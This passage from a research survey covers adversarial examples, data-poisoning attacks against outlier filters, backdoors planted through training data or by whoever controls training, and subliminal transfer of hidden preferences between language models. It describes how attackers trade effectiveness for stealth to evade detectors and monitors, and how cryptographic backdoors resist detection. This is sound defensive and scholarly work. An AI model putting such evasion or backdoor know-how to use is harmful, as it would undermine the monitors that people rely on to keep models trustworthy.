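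The theorem applies only to measures of distance that obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. It doesn't apply to stickers and printed patches, because researchers usually measure a patch by how many adjoining pixels it covers, and that measure doesn't obey the inequality. Evading a detector can make a patch less effective. *SpaNN* (2025) tested patches that attackers had designed both to fool a program that locates objects in pictures and to evade the paper's own patch detector. Once the patches were stealthy enough to lower the detection rate, their effect on the program fell even faster than that rate did. The same patches also evaded several other detectors, so the loss of effectiveness was specific to the paper's detector.

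### Malware and text that must keep working

Attackers are more limited in how they can alter malware than photographs, because altered malware still has to run, while an altered photograph only has to look like the original. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) used a collection of Windows files, each of which a classifier represents by 2,381 features. An attacker could alter only 17 of those features without breaking the file.

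Those 17 were enough to fool the classifier on its own. The attack succeeded on about 78% of malware files with small changes and on up to 100% with large ones, even though the attackers knew only a tenth of the training data.

The study then added a drift detector, which flags files unlike those in the training data because the classifier is likely to be wrong about them. Human analysts inspected the 500 most unusual of about 6,200 files, so malware had to fool the classifier and stay out of that group. With one drift detector, CADE, making an already large change to the malware even larger could reduce the overall success rate. The larger changes did more to fool the classifier, but they gave the files feature values unlike anything in the training data.

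Not every drift detector produced this conflict. Transcendent, for example, measures how far a file lies from the boundary between malware and harmless software. It can classify a file far on the harmless side as normal even if CADE would flag it as unusual, so some changes that did badly against CADE did well against Transcendent. A second monitor adds the most difficulty for the attacker when it penalizes the same changes that fool the first.

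This experiment can't show whether evasion weakens the malware, because Yang and colleagues counted a file as a success if it got past both monitors and didn't test what it did afterwards. They took their list of 17 safe features from earlier research, and for a second collection made up of Android apps, they assumed that attackers could add any feature.

Text allows more freedom because a writer can express the same idea in many ways, but rewriting can damage the text. *TH-Bench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of disguising machine-written text against 13 detectors. It measured each method's evasion, text quality and computing requirements, and no method did well on all three.

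Their results on essays show the conflict. One simple detector scores a text by how predictable its words are. Given one machine-written and one human-written essay, it ranked the two correctly 91% of the time. The method that altered the meaning most reduced this to 47%, slightly worse than guessing, but the new text's similarity in meaning to the original was only 0.52 (1 means identical). The method that best preserved fluency made the essays slightly easier to detect, at 94%. A third method kept similarity at 0.98 and reduced correct rankings to 78%, but it was by far the slowest.

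The most effective method against this detector reduced the figure to 19%, so the detector usually mistook the machine's essay for the human's. The method needed a collection of texts similar to the ones being disguised. With a poorly matched collection, the figure stayed at 90%. As with the digit classifiers, how easily the attacker could evade detection depended heavily on what the attacker knew.

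The choice of detector also mattered. A detector trained on similar texts ranked essays correctly 99.9% of the time, and the best method reduced this only to 95%. But on humanities texts, the same detector's score fell from 96% to 66%.

Zheng and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their description of the conflict between evasion, quality and computing as an "impossibility triangle". Simple additions to three of the methods improved the quality of the text without making it easier to detect, and required little extra computation, so the original methods were some way short of the best achievable trade-off. The quality scores are also only proxies for how well the text serves its purpose. A clumsy sentence would not do the same harm to a student who wants a passing grade as to a propagandist who wants to persuade voters.

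### Paying with queries instead

So far the attacker has paid mainly in visible changes or lost quality. An attacker who can't see inside a classifier may pay in *queries*, which are test inputs that the attacker submits to see how the classifier responds. Researchers used to count all queries equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that a query the system flags costs much more, because it may get the attacker's account suspended. They write the cost as:

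cost = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of being flagged)

The system flagged at least half of the queries in earlier attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues designed attacks that made more harmless-looking queries so that fewer would be flagged. When the attacker's limit applied to the largest change in any pixel, their attacks made less than half as many flagged queries as the best earlier attack, with only 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries in total.

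When the limit applied to the overall change, avoiding flagged queries raised the total number of queries by a factor of 350 to 1,420. In one case, by the paper's figures, an attacker avoids about 340 flagged queries by making 1.1 million more unflagged ones, or about 3,300 for each flagged query avoided. The paper estimates from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flagged upload costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. The exchange is therefore worthwhile only if the true ratio is above about 3,300.

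They also tested a commercial filter for sexual images. The earlier attack needed 225 queries per image, of which 172 were flagged. The new one needed 311, but only 79 were flagged. On a platform that restricts an account after seven violations, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. The changes were noticeable but didn't hide what the images showed, so the payload survived.

Attacks can trade off other properties in the same way. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia et al., 2025) compared attacks on whether people noticed the changes, whether a detector did, and whether the attack survived the compression that websites apply to uploaded pictures. For the attack that people noticed least, only 1.3% of images kept nearly all their effect after compression. Both people and the detector easily spotted one of the attacks that needed the fewest queries. The paper's own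 attack reduced the detector to guessing and survived compression best, though only 19% of its images kept nearly all their effect. It needed about 8,100 queries for a typical image, more than the fastest attacks.

A defender can respond by monitoring the sequence of queries as well as each image. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes one such detector. One existing adaptive attack still produced adversarial examples against it, but only by adding substantial noise, which made the changes to the images more visible.

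### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers now attack their own detectors, as Carlini and Wagner recommended. *GraphRectify* (2026) and *USAD* (2026) propose new detectors and include attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. But *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates detectors of harmful prompts to language models, uses only published attacks and excludes adaptive attackers from its scope.

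Detectors still do poorly in adaptive tests. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked four standard detectors on three image datasets, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. Between 97% and 100% of the adversarial examples got past the detectors. Their own detector is a second network that checks the classifier's answer. When they trained it on adversarial examples aimed at the detector itself, 51% to 57% of attacks got past it at a false positive rate of about 5%. Without that training, nearly all attacks got past it.

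The improvement didn't carry over reliably to other attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far had trained the new detector only against attacks that limit the change in each pixel. When the limit applied to the overall change instead, about 95% of the examples got past the detector on two of the collections and 38% on the third.

Tramèr's theorem suggests that detectors could be better. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in 2022 resisted attack on about 79% of images when each pixel could change by up to 4/255. By the second construction, this implies a very slow detector that resists attack on about 79% of images at 8/255. The new detector stopped only about 43% of the adversarial examples at that limit. The two percentages don't measure exactly the same thing, but the gap is large. At present, the difficulty of building a good detector that runs at a practical speed seems to restrict defenders more than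 the doubling limit does.

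## Poisoned training data that must pass a filter

An adversarial example fools a trained model on one input. An attacker who can add to the training data can do broader damage, because the model may make more mistakes for every user. Many systems learn from product reviews, reported spam or sensor readings, so an attacker may need only a user account to add data.

The usual precaution against poisoned data is to discard outliers, meaning examples that look unlike the rest, and train on what is left. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat this as a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender starts with n clean examples. The attacker knows those examples and the defender's method, and can add εn poisoned examples but can't change the clean ones. At ε = 0.3, or "30% poison", there are 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones.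 The defender filters the combined data and trains on whatever passes. The payload is the resulting model's error rate on new data.

Without a filter, even one poisoned example can sometimes change a model as much as the attacker likes. The reason lies in how training works. A linear classifier gives each example a score, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. Training looks for the model with the lowest average *loss*, and one standard choice is

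loss = max(0, 1 − y × score)

where y is +1 or −1, depending on the example's label. A confident correct answer costs nothing and a wrong answer costs at least 1, but there is no upper limit. If a model gives a positive example a score of −50, the loss is 51, so one extreme example can outweigh dozens of ordinary ones. A filter protects the model by limiting how extreme an example can be.

### A limit on the damage

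Any filter of this kind defines a permitted region, the set of examples it would let through. Steinhardt and colleagues use that region to bound the damage from every possible attack.

They start from the loss on new data, which is close to the average loss on the clean training data if there is enough data and the model doesn't overfit. Adding the poisoned examples to the sum can only increase it, because a loss is never negative. The defender's training minimizes this larger sum, provided that the filter hasn't discarded clean examples that matter. The worst loss on new data is therefore at most about

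M = max over poison in the region, min over models, of (clean loss + ε × average loss on the poison)

This is a minimax problem: the attacker chooses the poison to make the sum large, and the defender responds with the model that makes it small. There are far too many possible sets of poisoned examples to check, so the next step is to reverse the order and let the attacker choose after seeing the model. That can only help the attacker, so the result is still an upper bound:

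M ≤ min over models of (clean loss + ε × worst loss anywhere in the region)

Against a fixed model, the attacker does best by putting all the poison at the single worst point in the region the filter accepts, so the attacker only has to search for one example instead of a set of them.

Putting any model into the last formula gives a valid bound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a clean loss of 0.02 and a loss of at most 0.2 anywhere in the region. At 30% poison, the bound is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. Each mistake has a loss of at least 1, so a loss of 0.08 means an error rate of at most 8%. If the region were large enough for the worst loss to reach 5, the bound would be 1.52, which doesn't rule out any error rate. The defender is safe if some model fits the clean data and isn't badly wrong anywhere the filter permits.

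Steinhardt and colleagues calculate the bound by repeatedly finding the worst permitted example for the current model and then adjusting the model. The examples they collect form an actual attack, whose effect is a lower bound on M. If the loss is convex (roughly, if training can't get stuck in a poor solution), the gap between the two bounds disappears as the number of examples grows. On some datasets the two bounds nearly meet, so a better attack could have little additional effect.

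The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks because their loss isn't convex. Calculating it also requires the clean data, which a defender under attack doesn't have, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to test a filter during design.

### Why film reviews were easier to poison than digits

Their first experiments gave the filter the true center of each class, which is an unrealistic advantage. The filter combined the two rules described earlier. It discarded an example if its overall distance from its class center was too large, or if its distance along the line joining the two centers was too large.

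Filtering worked very well on two image datasets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and the other, called Dogfish, of photographs of dogs and fish. Even with 30% poison, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised the error above 4%. The certified upper limits on the error were 7% for the digits and 10% for Dogfish.

The same kind of filter failed on IMDB film reviews, which the model classified as positive or negative. Adding 750 fake reviews to 25,000 real ones (3% poison) raised the model's error rate from 12% to 23%.

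Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the number of *dimensions*, the measurements that describe each example. A digit has 784, one per pixel, while a review has 89,527, one per word in the dataset's vocabulary. Most of those words have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. These irrelevant dimensions enlarge the permitted region without moving the two classes further apart.

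A simple calculation shows why that helps an attacker. If each example has 100 independent measurements, each typically 1 unit from its average, then an example is about √100 = 10 units from its class center. The filter has to allow at least that distance or it will discard most of the clean data. With 10,000 measurements, it has to allow about 100 units. A clean example's distance comes from thousands of small, unrelated deviations, and it rarely goes more than 2 or 3 units in any one direction. An attacker can place a poisoned example the full 100 units away in a single direction. The second rule prevents this only along the line between the class centers.

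Koh and colleagues point to a matching result in statistics. Many traditional methods for resisting outliers have errors that grow with the square root of the number of dimensions. They still call the dimension argument speculation, and their own results suggest that it is incomplete. They added 3% poison to the same datasets and to a collection of spam from the company Enron:

| Dataset | Training examples | Dimensions | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
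|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (1 or 7) | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron spam | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

The error rises down the table along with the number of dimensions. But the poison added less error to the reviews (about 17 percentage points) than to the spam (21), even though the reviews have 17 times as many dimensions. The reviews also have six times as many training examples, which may have protected them. Koh and colleagues suggest that how cleanly a straight boundary can separate the two classes may also matter. Four datasets are too few to tell these explanations apart.

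### When the poison moves the filter

A real defender doesn't know the true class centers and has to estimate them from data that includes the poison. Steinhardt and colleagues repeated the image experiments with a filter that estimates the centers this way. At 30% poison, the error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish.

The attacker could now change the permitted region as well as choose points inside it. A large group of poisoned examples shifts the estimated center of its class, which rotates the line joining the two centers. The second rule then measures distance in the wrong direction and lets through examples far outside the original region. The first rule, which limits distance in every direction, wasn't enough to exclude those examples.

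This attack needs a lot of poison. With 5% poison or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that both image datasets were safe, because so few examples can't move the centers far. Fitting the filter on data the attacker can't reach, if there is any, would also prevent the attack.

Failing to find this attack doesn't prove that a filter is safe from it. Koh and colleagues later attacked the digits at 30% poison with a more general method. When they treated the filter as fixed, the error rose by only 1.1 percentage points, which on its own would have made the filter look almost perfect. When they allowed for the filter's response to the poison, the error rose by 7.5 points. The earlier attack, which used a method designed for this problem, had raised it by 39 points.

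### Five filters and 3% poison

Koh and colleagues focused on attackers who control at most 3% of the data, which they consider more realistic. They used five filters. Each used the poisoned data to estimate what was normal, then discarded the most unusual 5% of each class. Two were the distance rules already described. The third discarded examples that a model trained on all the data fit badly, the fourth discarded examples that departed from the main patterns of variation in the data, and the fifth discarded examples far from their nearest neighbors.

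An attack counted as a success only if it substantially raised the error no matter which of the five filters the defender used. Only attacks designed to pass the filters succeeded, producing the errors in the table of 24% on spam and 29% on reviews.

The filters differed greatly in how much they limited the attacker. Without the rule limiting distance in every direction, an attacker could change the model at will. The rule for the line between the centers reduced the error by a few percentage points. The attacks would have been just as effective without the fourth and fifth filters.

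The nearest-neighbor filter flags isolated examples, so attackers can evade it by placing poisoned examples close together. Koh and colleagues proved that this doesn't weaken the attack for two standard kinds of linear classifier, provided the permitted region is fixed and has no dents or holes. If an attacker can produce a model with scattered examples, they can produce the same model with the same number of examples at just two locations, one for each class.

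The filter that discards badly fitted examples was harder to evade, and its effect depended on what the attacker knew. An improved version of the 2017 attack that ignored this filter reached an error of only 10.0% on the spam data. When Koh and colleagues also required the finished model to fit the poison well, the attack reached 23.7%. But the filter became effective again when the defender trained the model slightly differently from how the attacker expected, because the attacker has to predict the finished model to pass this filter and had predicted it wrongly. This mistake made the other four filters only slightly more effective.

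The extra computing needed was small. One of the three attacks took 27 seconds on two processor cores to find poison that raised the spam error to 17%, and the slowest took almost five hours.

Adding 3% poison raised error on the spam dataset by 21 percentage points. Koh and colleagues attribute this outsized effect to the loss used in training. If training could directly minimize the number of mistakes, 3% poison could add only about 3 points of error on the training data, because each poisoned example would count as at most one mistake. But finding the model with the fewest mistakes is usually too hard to compute, so practical methods use a loss with no upper limit. A loss with a limit might resist poison better, but training could then settle on a poor model, and an attacker might try to cause that.

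Koh and colleagues doubt that a better outlier detector would solve the problem. For many kinds of data, including data that follow a bell curve, an attacker can substantially distort the averages even if the filter is built from an exact description of normal data. Each poisoned example can look plausible by itself while together they shift the averages in the same direction.

### Many weak points instead of a few strong ones

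Poison works differently on models that predict a number instead of a category, because every example can pull the prediction slightly up or down. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues studied attacks on such *regression* models, which predicted loan interest rates, house prices, energy use and heart disease. They varied the weight α described earlier from 1, where the attacker cared only about damage, down to 0.1, where the attacker cared almost only about stealth. The attacker didn't know which defense the model had.

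The measure of stealth depends on how far each poisoned point lies from the line that the model would have learned from clean data. The risk of detection is lowest for points about one typical error away from that line, where many honest points lie. Such a point can move the line only a little. In tests without any defense, the model's error fell as α fell.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that the extra points needed to make up for this are often easy to add. Industrial training data commonly come from large numbers of sensors made by a few suppliers, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one sensor can use it on all the others with almost no extra effort. They therefore tested poisoning up to 45% of the whole training set.

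Three existing defenses did badly. TRIM repeatedly fits a model, keeping only the points closest to its predictions for the next fit. SEVER removes points that have unusually large influence on the model during training. Huber regression keeps every point but reduces the influence of large errors. When the attacker gave most weight to stealth, most of these defenses left the model with a larger error than no defense would have. Even at α = 1, some of them helped only when the poison made up less than about 15% of the data.

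TRIM discards the points that fit worst, on the assumption that they are poisoned. This can do harm because the fitted line moves toward the poisoned points as their number grows. Eventually the clean points fit worse than the poisoned ones, and the filter discards the clean points. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points at a poisoning rate of about 24%, even though it was given their exact number.

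Part of the harm may come from how the study set up the defenses. Most of them need to know in advance how many points to reject, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had them reject 40% in every test. When 10% of the data is poisoned, such a filter discards honest points amounting to at least 30% of the data, even if it finds all the poison. The stealthiest attacks also did the least damage, so a defense had little to repair, and even a small side effect could leave the model worse off than with no defense. The results are a strong warning against filters with a fixed rejection rate, but they are less informative about a defender who could estimate the amount of poison.

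The study's own defense, *BayesClean*, doesn't need that estimate. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range of likely values around each prediction. The width of the range reflects both noise in the data and uncertainty about the fitted line. BayesClean accepts points near the prediction, flags those further out for inspection and rejects the most distant. In the experiments, it rejected the flagged points too.

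Adding clean points normally narrows the range. Poison that is inconsistent with the clean data widens it by making the data look noisier. The wider range keeps more of the clean points that TRIM would discard after the poison has shifted the regression line.

BayesClean did about as well as the other defenses against small amounts of poison and undisguised attacks. Above roughly 20% to 30% poison, it did better than most of them, including when the attacker valued stealth. Its benefit was also steadier, and sometimes grew with the amount of poison. DUTI also did well, but it had a small set of trusted data, which BayesClean doesn't need. On neural networks, BayesClean was competitive in most cases, but defenses still sometimes made the model worse.

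Two things make these results less reassuring. BayesClean accepted only points within half a standard deviation of its prediction. If errors follow a bell curve, only about 38% of points fall in that range, so BayesClean may discard much honest data. The attacks also did not account for BayesClean, so the results provide little evidence about adaptive attackers.

### Robots that learn from their own records

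Some robots plan with a *world model*, a learned program that predicts the results of possible actions. The robot uses it to compare many sequences of actions, then takes the first step of the best one. Developers may keep training the world model on records of the robot's own experience, so anyone who can alter those records can change the robot's plans.

Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, tested this in simulation. Their attacker could change the recorded outcome in up to 10% of 5,000 records and, in the main experiments, knew the world model exactly. The attacker first searched for a world model that predicted fairly accurately but led to bad plans, then altered the records so that ordinary training would push the robot's model toward it. The attacker kept these changes about as large as the model's normal errors.

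For comparison, Hu and colleagues also replaced the robot's world model directly with the harmful one. The table gives the average score on five tasks, and the last column gives the damage from the poisoned records as a share of the damage from direct replacement.

| Task | No attack | Poisoned records | Model replaced | Share of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 868 | 775 | 307 | 17% |
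| Dog running | 637 | 478 | 270 | 43% |
| Cheetah running | 838 | 806 | 389 | 7% |
| Pushing an object | 1,784 | 1,641 | 1,464 | 45% |
| Hand twirling a pen | 3,574 | 2,771 | 2,743 | 97% |

On the first three tasks, the attacker lost between 57% and 93% of the effect. That loss reflects both the need for stealth and the difficulty of controlling a model through a small share of its training data. On the pen task, the attacker lost almost none of the effect, but scores varied so much between runs that this figure is very uncertain. Choosing the target model carefully didn't always help at this level of stealth. On the pushing task, an attack aimed at a randomly altered model reduced the score to 1,476, doing more damage than the attack aimed at the carefully chosen one.

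Relaxing the stealth requirement generally increased the damage, but it could also make the attack easier to detect. Hu and colleagues tested a detector that adds up how far each recorded outcome departs from a clean model's prediction. On the pushing task, it caught 40% of the poisoned sequences in the least stealthy attack, at a false positive rate of 6%. At the stealth setting used for the table, it caught 8%, hardly better than chance. On the walking humanoid, it caught only 20% even in the least stealthy attack, at a false positive rate of 10%, but that test used just ten clean and ten poisoned sequences.

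The poisoned records again did more damage to the walking humanoid with the TRIM filter than without it. Hu and colleagues suspect that the poison caused TRIM to remove clean records, which would be the same failure as in the regression study.

When the number of altered records was fixed, the attack weakened as the total number of records grew, but it didn't disappear.

The attack was also easier to see in the finished model than in the data. On the pushing task, the altered records differed from a clean model's predictions by 8.1%, compared with 8.0% for normal records. But after training on the altered records, the world model's predictions were off by 17.1%, more than twice the clean model's 8.0%. For the walking humanoid, the increase was smaller, from 9.2% to 11.0%. The attacker can make each record look normal, but the robot plans badly only if its world model is wrong about something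 that matters to the plan. A monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens therefore measures the attack's effect more directly than one that checks the records. But it works only after training, when the robot may already have acted on a bad plan.

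## Backdoors and hidden preferences planted through training data

The poisoned world models predicted badly in ordinary use, which exposed the attack. An attacker can avoid this by choosing a narrower payload, such as a backdoor. If a small patch in one corner of the picture triggers an image classifier's backdoor, testing the classifier on ordinary pictures reveals almost nothing.

General damage is much easier to notice than a backdoor. The owner of the poisoned Enron spam filter, for example, would see the extra errors at the next test. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) put 50 poisoned images into CIFAR-10's training set of 50,000. The classifier then gave the attacker's answer for almost every picture with the trigger, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 95.3% to 95.2%.

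Testing more inputs hardly helps. If the trigger appears by chance in one input in a billion, for example, someone who tries a million random inputs has about a one in a thousand chance of seeing it.

The third drawback of stealth is that it limits which effects the attacker can choose. A backdoored model does no harm until someone shows it the trigger, so the attacker needs a way to reach the model again after training. A backdoor suits an attacker who wants to get one forbidden picture past a content filter, but not one who wants the filter to fail for everyone.

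### More poison makes a backdoor stronger and easier to find

A monitor can also examine the finished model for signs of a backdoor. Lukas and Kerschbaum used a detector that searches for small patterns that would make the model assign many pictures to the same category. Ordinary classifiers are also vulnerable to such patterns, so the detector compares the suspect model with a repaired copy and looks for patterns that work only on the original.

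Detectability is how often the detector ranks a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Effectiveness is the share of pictures with the trigger that the model puts in the category the attacker chose.

| Training images | Poisoned images | Effectiveness | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, with correct labels | 750 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
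| ImageNet | 100 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker who used only five images got more than two-thirds of the full effect, and the backdoor was barely detectable. Using 20 images made it almost perfectly reliable but much easier to find. Using more than 20 made it only slightly easier to find.

The attack did worse on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million larger photographs in 1,000 categories. At the same low detectability, the backdoor hardly worked, and when it worked well, the detector almost always found it. These results are less certain because Lukas and Kerschbaum trained only three ImageNet models for each setting.

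In the row with correct labels, the attacker is evading a different monitor, a person who checks the training data. In the other rows, the attacker puts the wrong label on each poisoned image, which that person could notice. Keeping the labels correct removes this clue, but the attacker then needed 150 times as many images for a slightly weaker backdoor, and the backdoor was much easier to detect by inspecting the finished model.

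A backdoor must also survive attempts to remove it. The owner of a suspect model can train it a little further on data known to be clean, though this lowers its accuracy. Repairing a CIFAR-10 model that had seen 10 poisoned images lowered its accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and repairing one that had seen 2,000 lowered it by nearly 2. An attacker who uses little poison to avoid detection therefore plants a backdoor that the owner can remove with little loss of accuracy, even without detecting it. Lukas and Kerschbaum tested six published attacks and reduced the success rate of each to 5% or less, while losing at most 2 points of accuracy. They used clean data amounting to 1% of the training set for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for ImageNet.

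The researchers then designed a poisoning attack to withstand their own repair method. It still succeeded at least 35% of the time after the repair, but it was easy to detect. They found no poisoning attack that was both hard to detect and hard to remove. CLIP, a much larger model that links pictures with text, was harder to repair, but its backdoors were easier to detect.

These results come from one detector and a few triggers, and the tradeoff between effectiveness and detectability varied by trigger. One published attack on ImageNet reached 0.46 effectiveness at 0.55 detectability, a far better result for the attacker than the patch in the table.

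### A later attack that reports no loss of effect

*LADDER* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a backdoor that seems to avoid the trade-off. The method searches automatically for a trigger that works reliably, changes the picture very little and survives common image processing such as blurring and compression. On five image collections, the trigger worked more than 99% of the time, and the backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by an average of only 0.23 percentage points.

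The two studies mean different things by stealth, however. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that researchers have used the word to mean that the poison is hard to detect, that only a small share of the data is poisoned, that the model's accuracy is unchanged, or that the poisoned examples are correctly labeled. They recommend distinguishing how hard the poisoned data are to detect from how hard the poisoned model is to detect. Lukas and Kerschbaum measured how hard the model is to detect, while the LADDER search minimizes changes to the image, which mainly concerns how hard the data are to detect.

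The LADDER attack also used much more poisoned data. It altered 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10, compared with the five that were nearly undetectable in the earlier study.

Liu and colleagues tested the finished models, and their LADDER backdoor evaded three well-known defenses. One of them, Neural Cleanse, also searches for a pattern that changes the model's answers. But Lukas and Kerschbaum had already found Neural Cleanse weaker than their own detector at every amount of poisoned data they tested. The LADDER tests didn't include that detector, so the two papers don't show whether it would find the backdoor.

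Three newer defenses did much better, cutting the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to 25.0%, 5.2% and 0.0%. They change how the model learns, for example by separating suspicious examples from the rest during training. Liu and colleagues attribute the 0.0% to the trigger changing the picture so little that the model learns it weakly and further training gradually erases it. The trigger's subtlety probably helped against the defense that left 25.0%, since more obvious triggers succeeded at most 4% of the time against it. Liu and colleagues treat these defenses as outside their main setting because the defender must control training, but a company that collects its data online and trains its own model has that control.

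In their own comparisons, making the trigger less visible also made the backdoor less likely to survive image processing. When the search ignored visibility, the backdoor survived 93.8% of the time. When the search also minimized visibility, the change to the picture became 11 times smaller and survival fell to 82.5%. Success on unprocessed pictures was almost 100% either way, so an experiment that measured only that would have missed the drop.

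### An attacker who controls the training

All of these detectors may be too weak. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that even a better detector could not always find a backdoor if the attacker carries out the training.

In one example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor and later sells advice to applicants on how to get approved by changing a few details in their applications. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

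One of their constructions works for any classifier, as long as the bank can only submit applications and read the answers. It uses a *digital signature*, a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message. The company adds a checker to the model that treats some unimportant digits of each application as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model reverses its answer. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which this model and the original model give different answers.

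The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Someone who studies the model's weights might still notice the checker, even though they couldn't trigger it.

The other construction hides the backdoor from a bank that has all the weights and training data. It applies to a simple kind of network in which the first layer is random numbers and training adjusts only the last layer. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and cheats only when it draws the random numbers. They look like draws from a bell curve but contain a secret pattern, and anyone who knows the pattern can reverse the model's answer to any input by changing the input slightly.

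Goldwasser and colleagues prove this by reduction, showing that an efficient test for the backdoor would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers have looked for fast solutions to those problems for decades and believe none exist.

A tester with unlimited computing power could find the pattern, but every known method takes too long. This limit differs from the one that KL divergence sets, which comes from a shortage of evidence.

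Concealment doesn't weaken the backdoor in either construction, since the attacker can still change the answer to every input. It's less clear how much the backdoor adds to what attackers can do without it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the 2022 paper didn't examine whether someone without the secret could find equally strong adversarial examples, and reports that such a person can efficiently do better than the model's creator. If so, attackers hardly need the backdoor. The 2026 paper presents a different backdoor and proves that it is far stronger.

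### Whether these backdoors survive further training

The bank could try to destroy a backdoor it can't find by training the model a little more. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this may fail against the signature-based backdoor. They prove that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives exactly the same answers but that gradient descent, the standard training method, can't change. The theorem doesn't address the risk of detection. A bank that saw no change after further training would have good reason to suspect tampering.

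The question was left open for the backdoor hidden in random numbers. The proof also covers only networks with one hidden layer, while practical models have many and training adjusts all of them. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the guarantee to modern image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors* says a construction of this kind withstood several defenses applied after training, but this is an experimental result, not a proof. The same paper describes an extension to some language models as far from practical because the cryptographic tools it needs are so inefficient.

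Lukas and Kerschbaum tested a cruder attack, which has not been proven undetectable, by someone who controls training. After repair, it still succeeded at least 75% of the time, and its detectability was at most 0.66. None of their poisoning attacks achieved as good a combination.

Some defenses don't depend on detection. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the company followed the procedure. It could also add random noise to several copies of each application and average the model's answers, which cancels the effect of any change much smaller than the noise. More noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for a larger change. But a larger change is easier to notice, so this defense makes the attack less stealthy than the undetectable backdoor was without it.

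### Poisoned data offer no cryptographic protection

Most attackers can't choose a model's random numbers or edit its weights. Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that attackers who can influence a model only through its training labels can't get the same kind of protection. For a language model, the label is the response that the attacker attaches to a training prompt.

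The argument concerns the trigger rule, which decides whether an input activates the backdoor. A defender who knows the rule can block every trigger, including new ones. If an attacker teaches a model the rule using 10,000 labeled examples, a defender with 10,000 examples of the same kind can run the same training procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too complicated for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker's training will also fail. Either way, the attacker gains no advantage from keeping the rule secret.

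Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers, and the secret rule depended on whether the number in one position was large. After training on 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models reacted correctly to 86% to 94% of new inputs, and the defender's models identified triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. A harder rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The backdoored models memorized most of their training examples for this rule, but both they and the defender's models did no better than chance on new inputs.

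The result assumes the defender has a supply of inputs labeled by whether they set off the backdoor, which may be hard to get. It also doesn't help determine whether a model has a backdoor. Kaneko tried to get the labels from an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. When the trigger was one or two strings of text, the tool's output was as useful as perfect labels. When three to eight strings all had to appear together, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed.

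More complicated triggers are therefore harder to find, but they are also harder to plant, because the number of samples the attacker needed rose with the number of strings.

### Preferences in data that never mention them

An ordinary data filter can catch a backdoor planted with obviously odd examples. The examples pair a trigger with a response that doesn't belong there, and someone who reads enough of them may see the connection. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that contain no visible sign of it.

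In one experiment, a "teacher" language model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers. Researchers then trained a "student" model on those numbers, and it developed the same preference. The numbers never mentioned owls, so a filter for mentions of owls would have removed none of them.

Later work suggests where the signal is. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when teachers with different preferences always choose their most probable next token (a word or part of a word), their texts differ only at the few tokens where the preference changes the choice. The preference is passed on much like a message hidden in text, except that nobody has to decode it. Excluding those tokens from the student's training largely prevents the student from acquiring the preference.

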